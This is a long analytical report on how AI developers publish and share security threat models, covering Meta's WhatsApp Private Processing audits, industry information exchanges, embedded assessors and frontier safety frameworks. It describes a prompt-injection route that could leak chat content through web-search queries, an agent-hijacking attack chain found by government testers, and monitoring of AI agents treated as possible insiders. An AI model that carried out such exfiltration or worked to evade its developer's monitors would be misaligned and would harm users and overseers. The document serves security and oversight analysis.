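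WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, but an AI model on a server has to read messages to summarise them. Meta's Private Processing therefore runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the server whose hardware is meant to keep out even the server's owner. Before sending any messages, the user's phone checks a signed measurement of the software running there, a step called attestation. Fastly, an outside company, relays the requests and hides who sent them, so that Meta can't steer a chosen person towards a compromised machine.

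Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced the threat model in April 2025, before the service launched. It names messages as the main asset and lists three types of adversary: insiders, suppliers, and users who attack other users. Meta's white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), gives a fuller version. By its third edition, in October 2026, it covered 17 threat scenarios and their mitigations, with a warning that the list is not exhaustive.

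Suppose a law firm has to decide whether its staff may use AI summaries in chats about clients.

| The firm's worry | What Meta's threat model offers | A reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| A Meta employee reads the messages. | Hardware isolation, attestation and a public log of the software in use | Allow summaries if independent tests support the design |
| Someone singles out one lawyer. | A relay that hides the user's identity when the phone connects | Allow summaries if the firm trusts the relay company to stay independent of Meta |
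| A government gets help from the chip maker. | Nothing, since collusion with hardware vendors is out of scope | Block AI features in the most sensitive chats |
| A message with hidden instructions makes the AI leak the chat. | An assurance that does not fit the rest of the white paper | Turn web search off |

The last row comes from reading two parts of the white paper together. In the entry on prompt injection, Meta reasons that an attacker gains nothing, because features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else. But according to a later chapter, some features can search the web. The model writes a query based on the conversation and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Hidden instructions might therefore make the model include part of a conversation in a query. Meta limits this risk by leaving out the user's identity and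 allowing at most five queries of 100 characters each per prompt, but 500 characters are enough for a client's name and a settlement figure.

The law firm can get all this from the public document, but the document can't show whether the service works as described. Meta hired two security companies to check. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 issues, eight of high severity. In one case, the server loaded some settings after the measurement that phones rely on. A malicious insider could have used those settings to run hostile code, and phones would still have accepted the server. The auditors delivered their draft in March 2025, but the account of the design in Meta's April post didn't reveal the flaw. Trail of Bits, which did the audit, reports in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's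 Private Inference* (2026) that Meta fully resolved 16 issues before launch, partly resolved four, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones open.

Hess and colleagues also published their own threat model. In the entry on stolen staff credentials, they state in one sentence that an outsider might obtain the logins of employees who can deploy code or change the infrastructure, then name the actor and, very broadly, the components affected. Another entry covers an engineer or supplier leaking model weights. A separate table lists seven scenarios that the service does not try to prevent by technical means or that fell outside the review. One is a specialised physical attack on the processors in Meta's data centres. Meta's white paper lists physical attacks as threats and describes measures against them, so a customer who read only that document might think the problem was closer to being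 solved than it is.

The other audit, reported in *Security and Privacy Assessment* by Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), took 115 person-days and produced 21 findings, 16 of which Meta fixed. The report also lists what users still have to take on trust, namely that Meta doesn't hide malicious behaviour in the parts that aren't open source, controls access to its signing keys, and doesn't collude with Fastly or with Cloudflare, which keeps the log of approved software. That list may be more useful to the law firm than the 17 scenarios.

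### Whether disclosure helps attackers

The most common objection to publishing a threat model is that it helps attackers plan. Kohnfelder and Shostack reply that a threat model describes a product's defences, and that any passage an attacker could use probably points to a flaw that needs fixing. They also argue that determined attackers will work out what they need on their own. Iran presumably worked hard to keep its Natanz nuclear site secret, but the Stuxnet attack apparently succeeded anyway.

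Natanz shows that secrecy may not stop a very capable state, but it is poor evidence about weaker attackers. A criminal group has far less time and money than a state, so a document that saved it weeks of searching would help it much more. Kohnfelder and Shostack concede that any product documentation may help attackers a little, but argue that it helps everyone else more. They are probably right about a design-level document that leaves out alert limits and account names.

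Publication can also bring in help. Senki's *Yes, Publish Your Threat Model!* gives the example of the Citicorp Center in New York, where a student's questions about the design led the structural engineer to discover that the building was dangerously weak. The story is a good argument for publishing designs, but because the engineer hadn't yet noticed the flaw, it doesn't settle whether to publish a weakness that the designer already knows about.

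### Misleading, copied and promotional threat models

In *Should We Publish Threat Models?*, Mavaddat accepts the aim of transparency but doubts that readers would learn much. He argues that a threat model detailed enough to be useful is usually too sensitive to share. Details about which threats the company prioritizes, or what a system does when a control fails, reveal its strategy even if no single line describes an attack. Redacting them can leave a checklist with little useful information.

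He also notes that a threat model records what the designers intended, and that the finished system may differ. The audits of Private Processing support this, since the flaw in the measurement was in the software, not the published design. But Meta's white paper was specific enough to expose the problem with web search, so a threat model can be both public and useful. In his reply to Mavaddat, Shostack asks at what point a cloud provider's published list of boundaries, threats and controls becomes a threat model. His examples suggest that companies already publish much of this material under other names.

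A developer can meet part of Mavaddat's criticism by dating each entry, separating working controls from planned ones, and publishing test results alongside the design. His worry that customers will treat intentions as guarantees is harder to address. A customer may put a secure component into an insecure system and not notice that the developer's assumptions don't hold there.

Competitors might copy a public threat model to avoid doing the work themselves. Kohnfelder and Shostack expect the copy to fit the rival's product badly and to expose the rival when somebody notices. For AI developers, copying may even be welcome, because a rival that adopts two-person approval after reading about it makes its weights safer, which benefits the public. A more serious risk is that an entry about a secret training method gives away the method, so the public version should refer only to "research methods".

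Publication also risks becoming marketing. Kohnfelder and Shostack promote public threat models as a sales tool, and Mavaddat warns that companies may try to make their threat models look complete to please outside readers. A practical test is whether the document contains anything that could lose the company a sale. Meta's does, because it discloses that search queries leave the protected environment unencrypted. At the other extreme, Kohnfelder and Shostack imagine a one-sentence threat model in which the company claims to have fully mitigated every threat it found. They note that a consumer protection agency might treat that sentence as a promise.

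### Gaps that take years to close

Kohnfelder and Shostack write mainly about products that customers install or connect to their own systems. Their argument is weaker for an AI developer's research cluster. No customers build on the cluster, so its threat model can't help them decide where to add controls. Fixing a flaw instead of hiding it is good advice when the repair takes weeks, but defending against the most capable states may take years of work on hardware, buildings and suppliers, and an attacker has to succeed only once in that time.

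The closest case that Kohnfelder and Shostack discuss is a product already on sale that must keep a weakness to work with older systems. They still favour disclosing the weakness, because customers can then prioritise moving to a safer version. Outsiders who learn of a gap in someone else's research cluster cannot protect themselves this way.

Some lasting gaps are nevertheless safe to publish. Meta discloses that the links between its graphics processors are unencrypted when a model runs on several of them, and that it is considering newer hardware that would fix this. Bakos Lang and colleagues think an attack on those links is improbable because it would require physical access, special equipment and knowledge of the model's internal layout. An attacker gains none of these by reading about the gap. The 50-gigabyte alert limit, by contrast, is immediately useful to anyone with a researcher's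 login.

For each gap, a developer should weigh how much work disclosure would save an attacker against what readers could do with the information. For the research cluster, the developer could state in the public version which attacker tier the defences are meant to stop and that they may not stop a higher one. This discloses the limit without showing where the defences are weakest. The details can go to people who can help close the gap or check on its progress.

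Redaction can also become a way to avoid embarrassment. To prevent that, each redaction should have an owner and an expiry date, after which someone has to justify it again.

### Publication or a confidentiality agreement

Many companies already show security documents to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Kohnfelder and Shostack consider this much better than nothing, but expect smaller benefits at a higher cost than from publishing the documents. The hospital would have to sign an agreement with each pump manufacturer before it could draw up a shortlist. Independent researchers would never see the documents, so the manufacturers would lose the criticism that makes a public document more credible.

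Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement can get more detail. A large customer of the invented developer might receive the public entry on stolen credentials, the date when two-person approval should be working, and a summary of the latest test. The alert limit should still stay inside the company, because the chance of a leak grows with every customer who signs. An agreement gives the developer grounds to sue after a leak, but it can't make the information secret again.

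Senki recommends that a company share its threat models in stages, first with all its staff, then with customers under an agreement, and finally with the public, inviting comments each time and rewarding people who find holes. An AI developer would have to hold back the entries on insider threats from the first stage. The sequence otherwise suits it well, because staff and customers can point out a dangerous passage before the developer publishes it.

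## Sharing confidential detail with rival developers, governments and assessors

Customers can use a threat model to protect themselves, but few can correct it. Rival developers, governments and outside assessors can correct it because each knows things the developer cannot find out alone, but they usually need some of the detail that the developer removed from the public version.

| Party | What it knows | What it usually lacks |
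|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their own systems, incidents and near misses | Attacks on rivals, and the plans of foreign intelligence services |
| Governments | State adversaries, often from secret sources | How developers' systems work, and what attackers do inside them |
| Assessors | How the defences of several developers compare | Whatever the developers decide not to show them |

An intelligence agency might be able to narrow the invented developer's estimate for threat B, the insider working for a state. But the agency can't see how attackers use a developer's models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes an attack, run mostly by AI, that Anthropic found through its own monitoring, and argues that such cases make it essential for companies and government to exchange information.

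METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gathered confidential information from several developers at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and explained how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public details it could disclose, and then published a single report. An assessor in that position can tell a developer that its monitoring is weaker than is typical among its rivals without naming any of them.

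### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The main channel between rival developers is a voluntary agreement from March 2025. The six companies that signed it, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out three kinds of information that members may exchange:

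- flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including who is behind an attempt and which attack vector they use
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

The invented developer's threats A, B and C (two ways of stealing weights and one of tampering with training) would all fit the definition of a threat. Stealing a training method fits less clearly, because the definition mentions only models. If researchers at two members had heard from the same suspicious recruiter, the members might therefore need a different channel to share this.

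The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, all for safety or security, such as improving monitoring, testing their own systems and preparing for incidents. A member that learns how thieves stole a rival's session tokens may use this to search its own logs, but not to tell customers that the rival is careless. The Forum kept the scope narrow so that the exchange connects the people who fix problems without overwhelming them with reports they can't use.

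Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to its *Progress Update*. The Forum reports that this led to concrete improvements, but it doesn't say how many warnings or repairs there were, or give an example of an attack that a warning stopped. It also doesn't say which members contribute, so outsiders can't tell whether some only receive. Developers outside the Forum can't take part yet, although it plans a trial with other leading AI companies.

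### Working together against adversarial distillation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires the same abilities. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. It becomes adversarial when an outsider does it at scale against the provider's terms. RAND's list of attack vectors already includes adversarial distillation, which it describes as rebuilding a model from its answers.

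In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to exchange information about such attempts through the Forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. They want to detect the copying, identify who is behind it and stop it. Pooling information should help with all three, since someone who spreads requests over several services may look like an ordinary heavy user to each of them.

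Little else about the exchange is public. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. It isn't known whether the companies share account details and internet addresses or only descriptions of suspicious patterns. They haven't shown how much of Chinese developers' progress depends on distillation.

The exchange has a commercial purpose as well as a security one. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. On security, the Forum's director argues in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) that a copied model gains the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that once someone releases the copy openly, any attacker can use it. Both motives are probably real, which makes it harder to separate security cooperation from an alliance against cheaper competitors.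 People familiar with the exchange told the Hindustan Times' source that the companies have kept it small because they are unsure what antitrust law allows.

### Exchanges with the US government

Many industries have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, through which companies warn each other about attacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one covering AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the White House's cyber director are supposed to set it up. *AI Integrity* also proposes that Homeland Security set up a similar centre.

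The centre was still under discussion in February 2026. An official at the cybersecurity agency CISA described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Developers could confuse the centre with a private body in Florida that has called itself the AI-ISAC since October 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

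Some people in the industry doubt that a new centre is necessary. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, argues for using existing ones in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting from scratch. Both speak for existing channels, so they have an interest in the answer, but they have a point about speed. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked dedicated systems for sharing information and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. That ranking shows strong demand for better channels, but not who should run them.

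A second channel is the early-access framework, a system in which AI companies would submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. An executive order from June 2026 calls for this system, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). Semafor reports that by August the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell which tests the government runs, who sees the results, or whether developers get any intelligence in return.

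Semafor's columnist thinks the real purpose is to give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. If so, an agency that finds a flaw in a model might keep it for its own use instead of reporting it to the developer. Before submitting a model, a developer should ask the agency to state in writing whether it will report flaws, and how soon.

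The same executive order created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems find. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, participation is voluntary, and the agencies involved check the reports, remove duplicates and coordinate repairs. An AI developer can report flaws its models discover and might receive early warning of flaws in software it uses. Gold Eagle would not help with threat B, a bribed engineer, because it handles only software flaws.

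### Hersman's proposal for a threat fusion centre

None of these channels is designed to carry secret intelligence to developers. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes filling that gap with an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body in which government and company staff with security clearances would analyse threats together.

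Hersman's main example is from June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic disputed the decision and restored access on 30 June. She argues that the two sides had no shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went along. In her design, companies would receive intelligence that lets them compare theoretical risks with what attackers are actually doing. Agencies would receive fast, consistent reports of suspicious behaviour, edited to protect sensitive details.

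The proposal mainly addresses misuse of models, especially for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rather than theft of weights, but the same cleared staff and secure rooms could be used for briefings on espionage. Lack of trust is a bigger problem, because a company may hesitate to send candid reports to a government that has just taken its best product off the market. Hersman acknowledges that trust is low and sees this as a reason to build the centre before the next crisis, but the centre won't remove the government's power over the companies. Clear limits on how agencies may use the reports would help more.

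### Government testers in the US and Britain

A government can give useful information back without revealing secrets. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The access helped CAISI's testers understand the system's design before they attacked the released version.

CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought that other defences made them useless to an attacker. The testers then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time and let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. A team that scored each vulnerability separately could easily have given both a low priority.

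Britain's equivalent is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has its own voluntary agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI says the results of its work with the two institutes include joint tests of safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI has reason to present its own partnerships well, but its account of the ChatGPT Agent flaws is specific and doesn't flatter the product.

### Assessors who work inside the company

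An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside a developer, with access to some of its internal systems, and reports on what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in autumn 2026. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* for Anthropic. For OpenAI, it relies mostly on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by the commentator thezvi.

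| Assessor | Task | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval but with narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Two reports, with confidential information redacted |
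| METR at OpenAI | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Samples of model versions, test results and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, with confidential information redacted |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Selected models, the tests, their results and safety documents | Its findings, except results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
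| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without a precise definition | Lessons from the work, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Anthropic has the more open arrangement. The six METR assessors have office space and company hardware, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden content. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the assessors as they would to colleagues working on similar risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds details of model architecture because the assessors may also work for other developers, but says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. METR also keeps the team separate from the rest of its staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other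 projects.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. The company may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its report. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently, and this restriction could matter more in practice. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

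Access to employees is also limited. If someone who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who knows that a documented control isn't in place would therefore have to be identified to OpenAI before discussing it with Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

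Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual researchers and chooses which staff they may interview. Anthropic chooses its assessors too. Their findings can still be useful, but a reader should give more weight to a problem they report than to a clean result, since the company influenced what they could examine.

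Lack of time can limit an assessment as much as lack of access. Three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material. One of the researchers later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to a trial at OpenAI in July and August 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two organisations could not disclose where OpenAI had made redactions. The terms have since improved, and Apollo and METR can now do so in some form.

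The four assessments at OpenAI mostly cover one entry in a threat model, the developer's own models as insiders. They don't cover criminals with stolen passwords or engineers who work for a foreign state. thezvi adds that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A board that wants outside confirmation of its defences against threat A would also need a security audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend audits that cover the whole organisation, including information security. They propose four levels of assurance to show readers how far an auditor relied on the company's word. They consider the two highest levels infeasible for now, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception.

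### Choosing what each recipient gets

A developer can decide what to share by asking what the recipient will do with it. A rival needs the traces an attacker left so that it can search its own systems, but it doesn't need the developer's loss estimate. An assessor who is checking the copy alert needs its exact limit. An intelligence agency may need the name of an employee whom a foreign recruiter approached, but the developer should not share that name with any rival.

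A developer that sets up tiers of access doesn't have to negotiate every case separately. Anthropic is setting up three tiers for its assessors. In the lowest, assessors examine a narrow question and need permission to publish. In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they may challenge. METR is in the highest tier, with access like an employee's and publication rights similar to the middle tier's. Tiers also let a developer widen an assessor's access as trust grows. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started in the lowest tier and may move up after its first review.

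The recipient must also know whom it may tell. Security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. RED information is only for the individuals who receive it. Recipients may share AMBER information with people in their organisation and its clients who need to know, while AMBER+STRICT excludes clients. GREEN information may circulate within a community, such as AI developers, but not in public. CLEAR information may be shared with anyone. The invented developer might label its information as follows.

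| Information | Recipient | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to make session tokens expire quickly | Anyone | CLEAR |
| How thieves stole a session token | Security teams at other developers | GREEN |
| Internet addresses the thieves used | Other developers, and any of their customers at risk | AMBER |
| A service account with excessive rights, not yet repaired | The assessor's organisation | AMBER+STRICT |
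| The 50-gigabyte alert limit | Named assessors, on the developer's premises | RED |
| The employee whom a foreign recruiter approached | Named government officials | RED |

The labels depend on the recipient's good faith and don't override laws that let the public request government records. They also restrict who may see information but not how recipients may use it, so a developer still needs a contract that lists permitted uses, such as the Forum's nine. Meserole wants the government to clarify when it might have to disclose information that companies volunteer. Until it does, a developer should assume that a document it sends to an agency could become public, and should ask the agency about disclosure before sending it.

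### Antitrust law and fear of regulators

When competitors meet in private, antitrust authorities may suspect them of coordinating prices or dividing up customers. Developers can reduce this risk by sending security staff rather than sales staff, keeping a written agenda, and banning talk of prices, release dates and customers. These steps also protect commercial secrets. An attack report can reveal a lot about a developer's systems, so someone should remove details such as the size of the research cluster before rivals receive it.

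The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives US companies some legal protection. It authorises them to exchange defensive measures and technical signs of attacks with each other and the government, and shields specified kinds of sharing from liability. The law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. A House bill would extend it until 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Even if the bill passes, the law may not clearly cover adversarial distillation, since a customer who asks a model many questions hasn't necessarily broken into anything.

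Companies are as wary of regulators as they are of rivals. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing information triggers a duty to report. It recommends formal reports to an authority for serious incidents and a separate, voluntary channel for near misses and early signs. Companies have some reason to worry. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

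Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that a new federal council where companies can discuss attacks lacks the liability protection its predecessor gave participants. According to the security chief of the health sector's sharing centre, such legal exposure keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents. Companies favour broad protection, but too much could let them hide negligence. A reasonable compromise would protect them from liability for sharing a warning, but not for the failure that made it necessary. In November a federal AI task force discussed how operators in banking, energy and emergency services could report attacks without fearing legal consequences, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes no decision.

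### Security clearances and the shared store

An employee with a security clearance can hear a secret but can't repeat it to colleagues without clearance. Suppose an agency tells the invented developer's security chief that a foreign service is recruiting AI engineers, and the chief raises the estimate for threat B from 4% to 8%. The expected annual loss from that threat doubles to $80 million. The board then has to approve spending without seeing the evidence for the new estimate, and the engineers have to build controls without knowing exactly what they are for.

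The chief can reduce this problem by asking the agency for an unclassified version that states what to do, such as checking contacts with a certain kind of recruiter. It also helps if at least one board member has a security clearance and can question the evidence. The register can then include the date of the briefing and, if the agency permits, the new estimate, but not the content of the briefing.

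A collection of several developers' weaknesses is a valuable target for attackers. The assessor METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that nothing sensitive was reached, but the incidents show that attackers are interested in assessors as well as developers.

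Confidential information is safest when it never leaves the developer. In the summer trial at OpenAI, the assessors worked on company devices that stayed on the premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site, or having an AI system summarise it for the rest. When information has to leave, the developer should send only the fields the recipient needs and set a date for deleting them. It should also list the place where the recipient stores the information as an asset in the developer's own threat model, with an owner who checks how the recipient protects it.

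### Warnings that people can act on

A useful warning includes the attack vector, the systems at risk, the traces to look for and a first step to take. An engineer can't act on "state actors are targeting AI companies" alone. The warning should also include how certain the sender is and whom to ask for more information. Shared severity scales help the recipient decide how quickly to respond. Meserole advises prioritizing useful information over volume, since recipients can miss important warnings when they receive too much technical data.

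AI agents make this harder, because their failures often have no patch and leave no fixed trace to search for. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed in August 2026, would address such failures. More than 120 technology organisations back it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, analyse them together and turn the results into tests and detection rules that others can reuse. One security specialist expects near misses to be the most valuable, since an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary never makes the news. SAFE is still a draft, and companies may be slow to volunteer failures that nobody else has noticed.

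Other industries give some reason to think that rivals will cooperate. In 2026, AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and five other US communications companies founded a sharing centre to overcome blind spots in their individual defences, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026). Their security chiefs make up its first board. These competitors evidently consider the exchange worth their time, but it is too early to tell whether the centre reduces losses. An AI developer that joins an exchange can collect evidence by recording what it changed after each warning. If it changes nothing after hundreds of warnings in a year, either the warnings are too vague or its staff aren't reading them.

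## What developers publish and what the law makes them document

AI developers choose what to tell rivals and assessors, but several laws now determine part of what they must document. The main document is the frontier safety framework, a policy in which a developer explains how it will manage its models' most serious risks. METR proposed the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists twelve developers with such a policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act as laws that built on these frameworks. That origin helps explain why the laws mostly require a developer to have a plan and follow it, without specifying how strong the plan must be.

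### Which attackers four developers plan for

Anthropic is the most specific about attackers. It gives its strongest models AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says these are aimed at most attackers without state backing, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not aimed at state programmes that target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders".

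The exclusion of sophisticated insiders is broader than the term suggests, because Anthropic counts insiders as sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access, regardless of skill. Any researcher whose job involves the weights would qualify. The invented developer's threat B, an insider who copies the weights for a state, would fall outside a programme with this exclusion. Anthropic's version history shows that until May 2025 the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company widened the exclusion eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model.

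As evidence, the February report lists ten controls. Several would help against threat A, the theft of weights with staff credentials. A second employee must approve access to the weights, privileged cloud logins expire after an hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks, which should make a stolen token useless on the thief's own computer. The list includes no test results, but Anthropic does give some for the system that monitors its own AI agents, which caught 91% of 187 simulated subtle attacks. Outsiders therefore have more measured evidence about defences against AI insiders than about defences against thieves.

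Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, keeps the same boundary. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, notes the admission that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states that use novel attacks. Yet for models that could replace scarce weapons experts, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt roughly SL4 security, which would have to stop many foreign intelligence agencies. Its own plan for such models promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Readers can at least see this gap, which Anthropic explains by saying that it can't commit alone to what the industry should do together.

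Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research. SL2 is meant to stop only lone professionals, not criminal groups or states. These levels are recommended minimums, and Google's actual defences may be much stronger.

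OpenAI divides its commitments between two documents. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lists types of control for highly capable models, including access management and independent audits, without tying them to a tier of attacker. The second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a chapter on security.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, is vaguer. Meta promises baseline controls against "internal and external threat actors" and excludes nobody by name. It distinguishes state from non-state actors and skilled from unskilled ones when it considers misuse of its models, but not when it considers theft. For models in its "high" risk class, Meta promises stronger protection of the weights without conditions. For those in the more dangerous "critical" class, it promises to prevent theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially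 practicable".

| Developer | Attackers covered | Attackers excluded | Evidence | Spending and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies, insiders without access to the weights | State programmes, about ten groups with state-level resources, insiders with access | Ten controls, some with redacted caveats; test results for the monitoring of its own models | Promises to fund ambitious security research, without figures |
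| OpenAI | No tier given in the 2025 framework | None named in the 2025 framework | Types of control, including audits | A "risk-based approach" to resources, without figures |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do | Attackers above the recommended level | None for security in the framework | No figures |
| Meta | "Internal and external threat actors" | None named | Promises an overview of weight security with each major release | Promises sufficient people, money and computing power, without figures |

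None of the four frameworks states a security budget or the number of security staff. Meta's chief AI officer must ensure that the director of alignment and risk has sufficient resources, but an outsider can't check what "sufficient" means. Budget figures over several years could show whether spending on security keeps pace with the value of the models, though they wouldn't prove that the defences work.

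### What the redactions hide

The main grounds for redacting a risk report under Anthropic's policy are legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists. It also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version misleads.

The position of a redaction can show an attacker which control has details worth hiding. In February, Anthropic placed a redaction notice beside the control that requires a second employee's approval. In August, according to rud.is, the company redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six. That is safer, but it leaves customers unsure which controls to rely on.

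The public version of the August report also omits simple ways to disable the monitoring of AI agents, so that these methods don't end up in search indexes or training data. A developer that lists its own models as insiders has good reason to do the same, because a future model may learn from whatever it publishes.

Some redactions probably go too far. Anthropic published criticism that a Claude model generated when reviewing the company's assessment of Claude models. According to that criticism, the company had removed an entire incident that was among the most informative about the models' behaviour, when it could have described the incident more abstractly. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

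A human reviewer from outside the company is a stronger check. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages missing from the public version of the February report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers also judge whether the redactions are reasonable. The policy requires an outside review only if Anthropic's oversight trust asks for one, or if a report both covers models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions.

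### How twelve frameworks scored in 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed comparison of what developers promise. Six researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a developer can see why it lost marks.

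Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so a much better framework was already possible.

| Part of the framework | What it includes | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Describing threats and how they could lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
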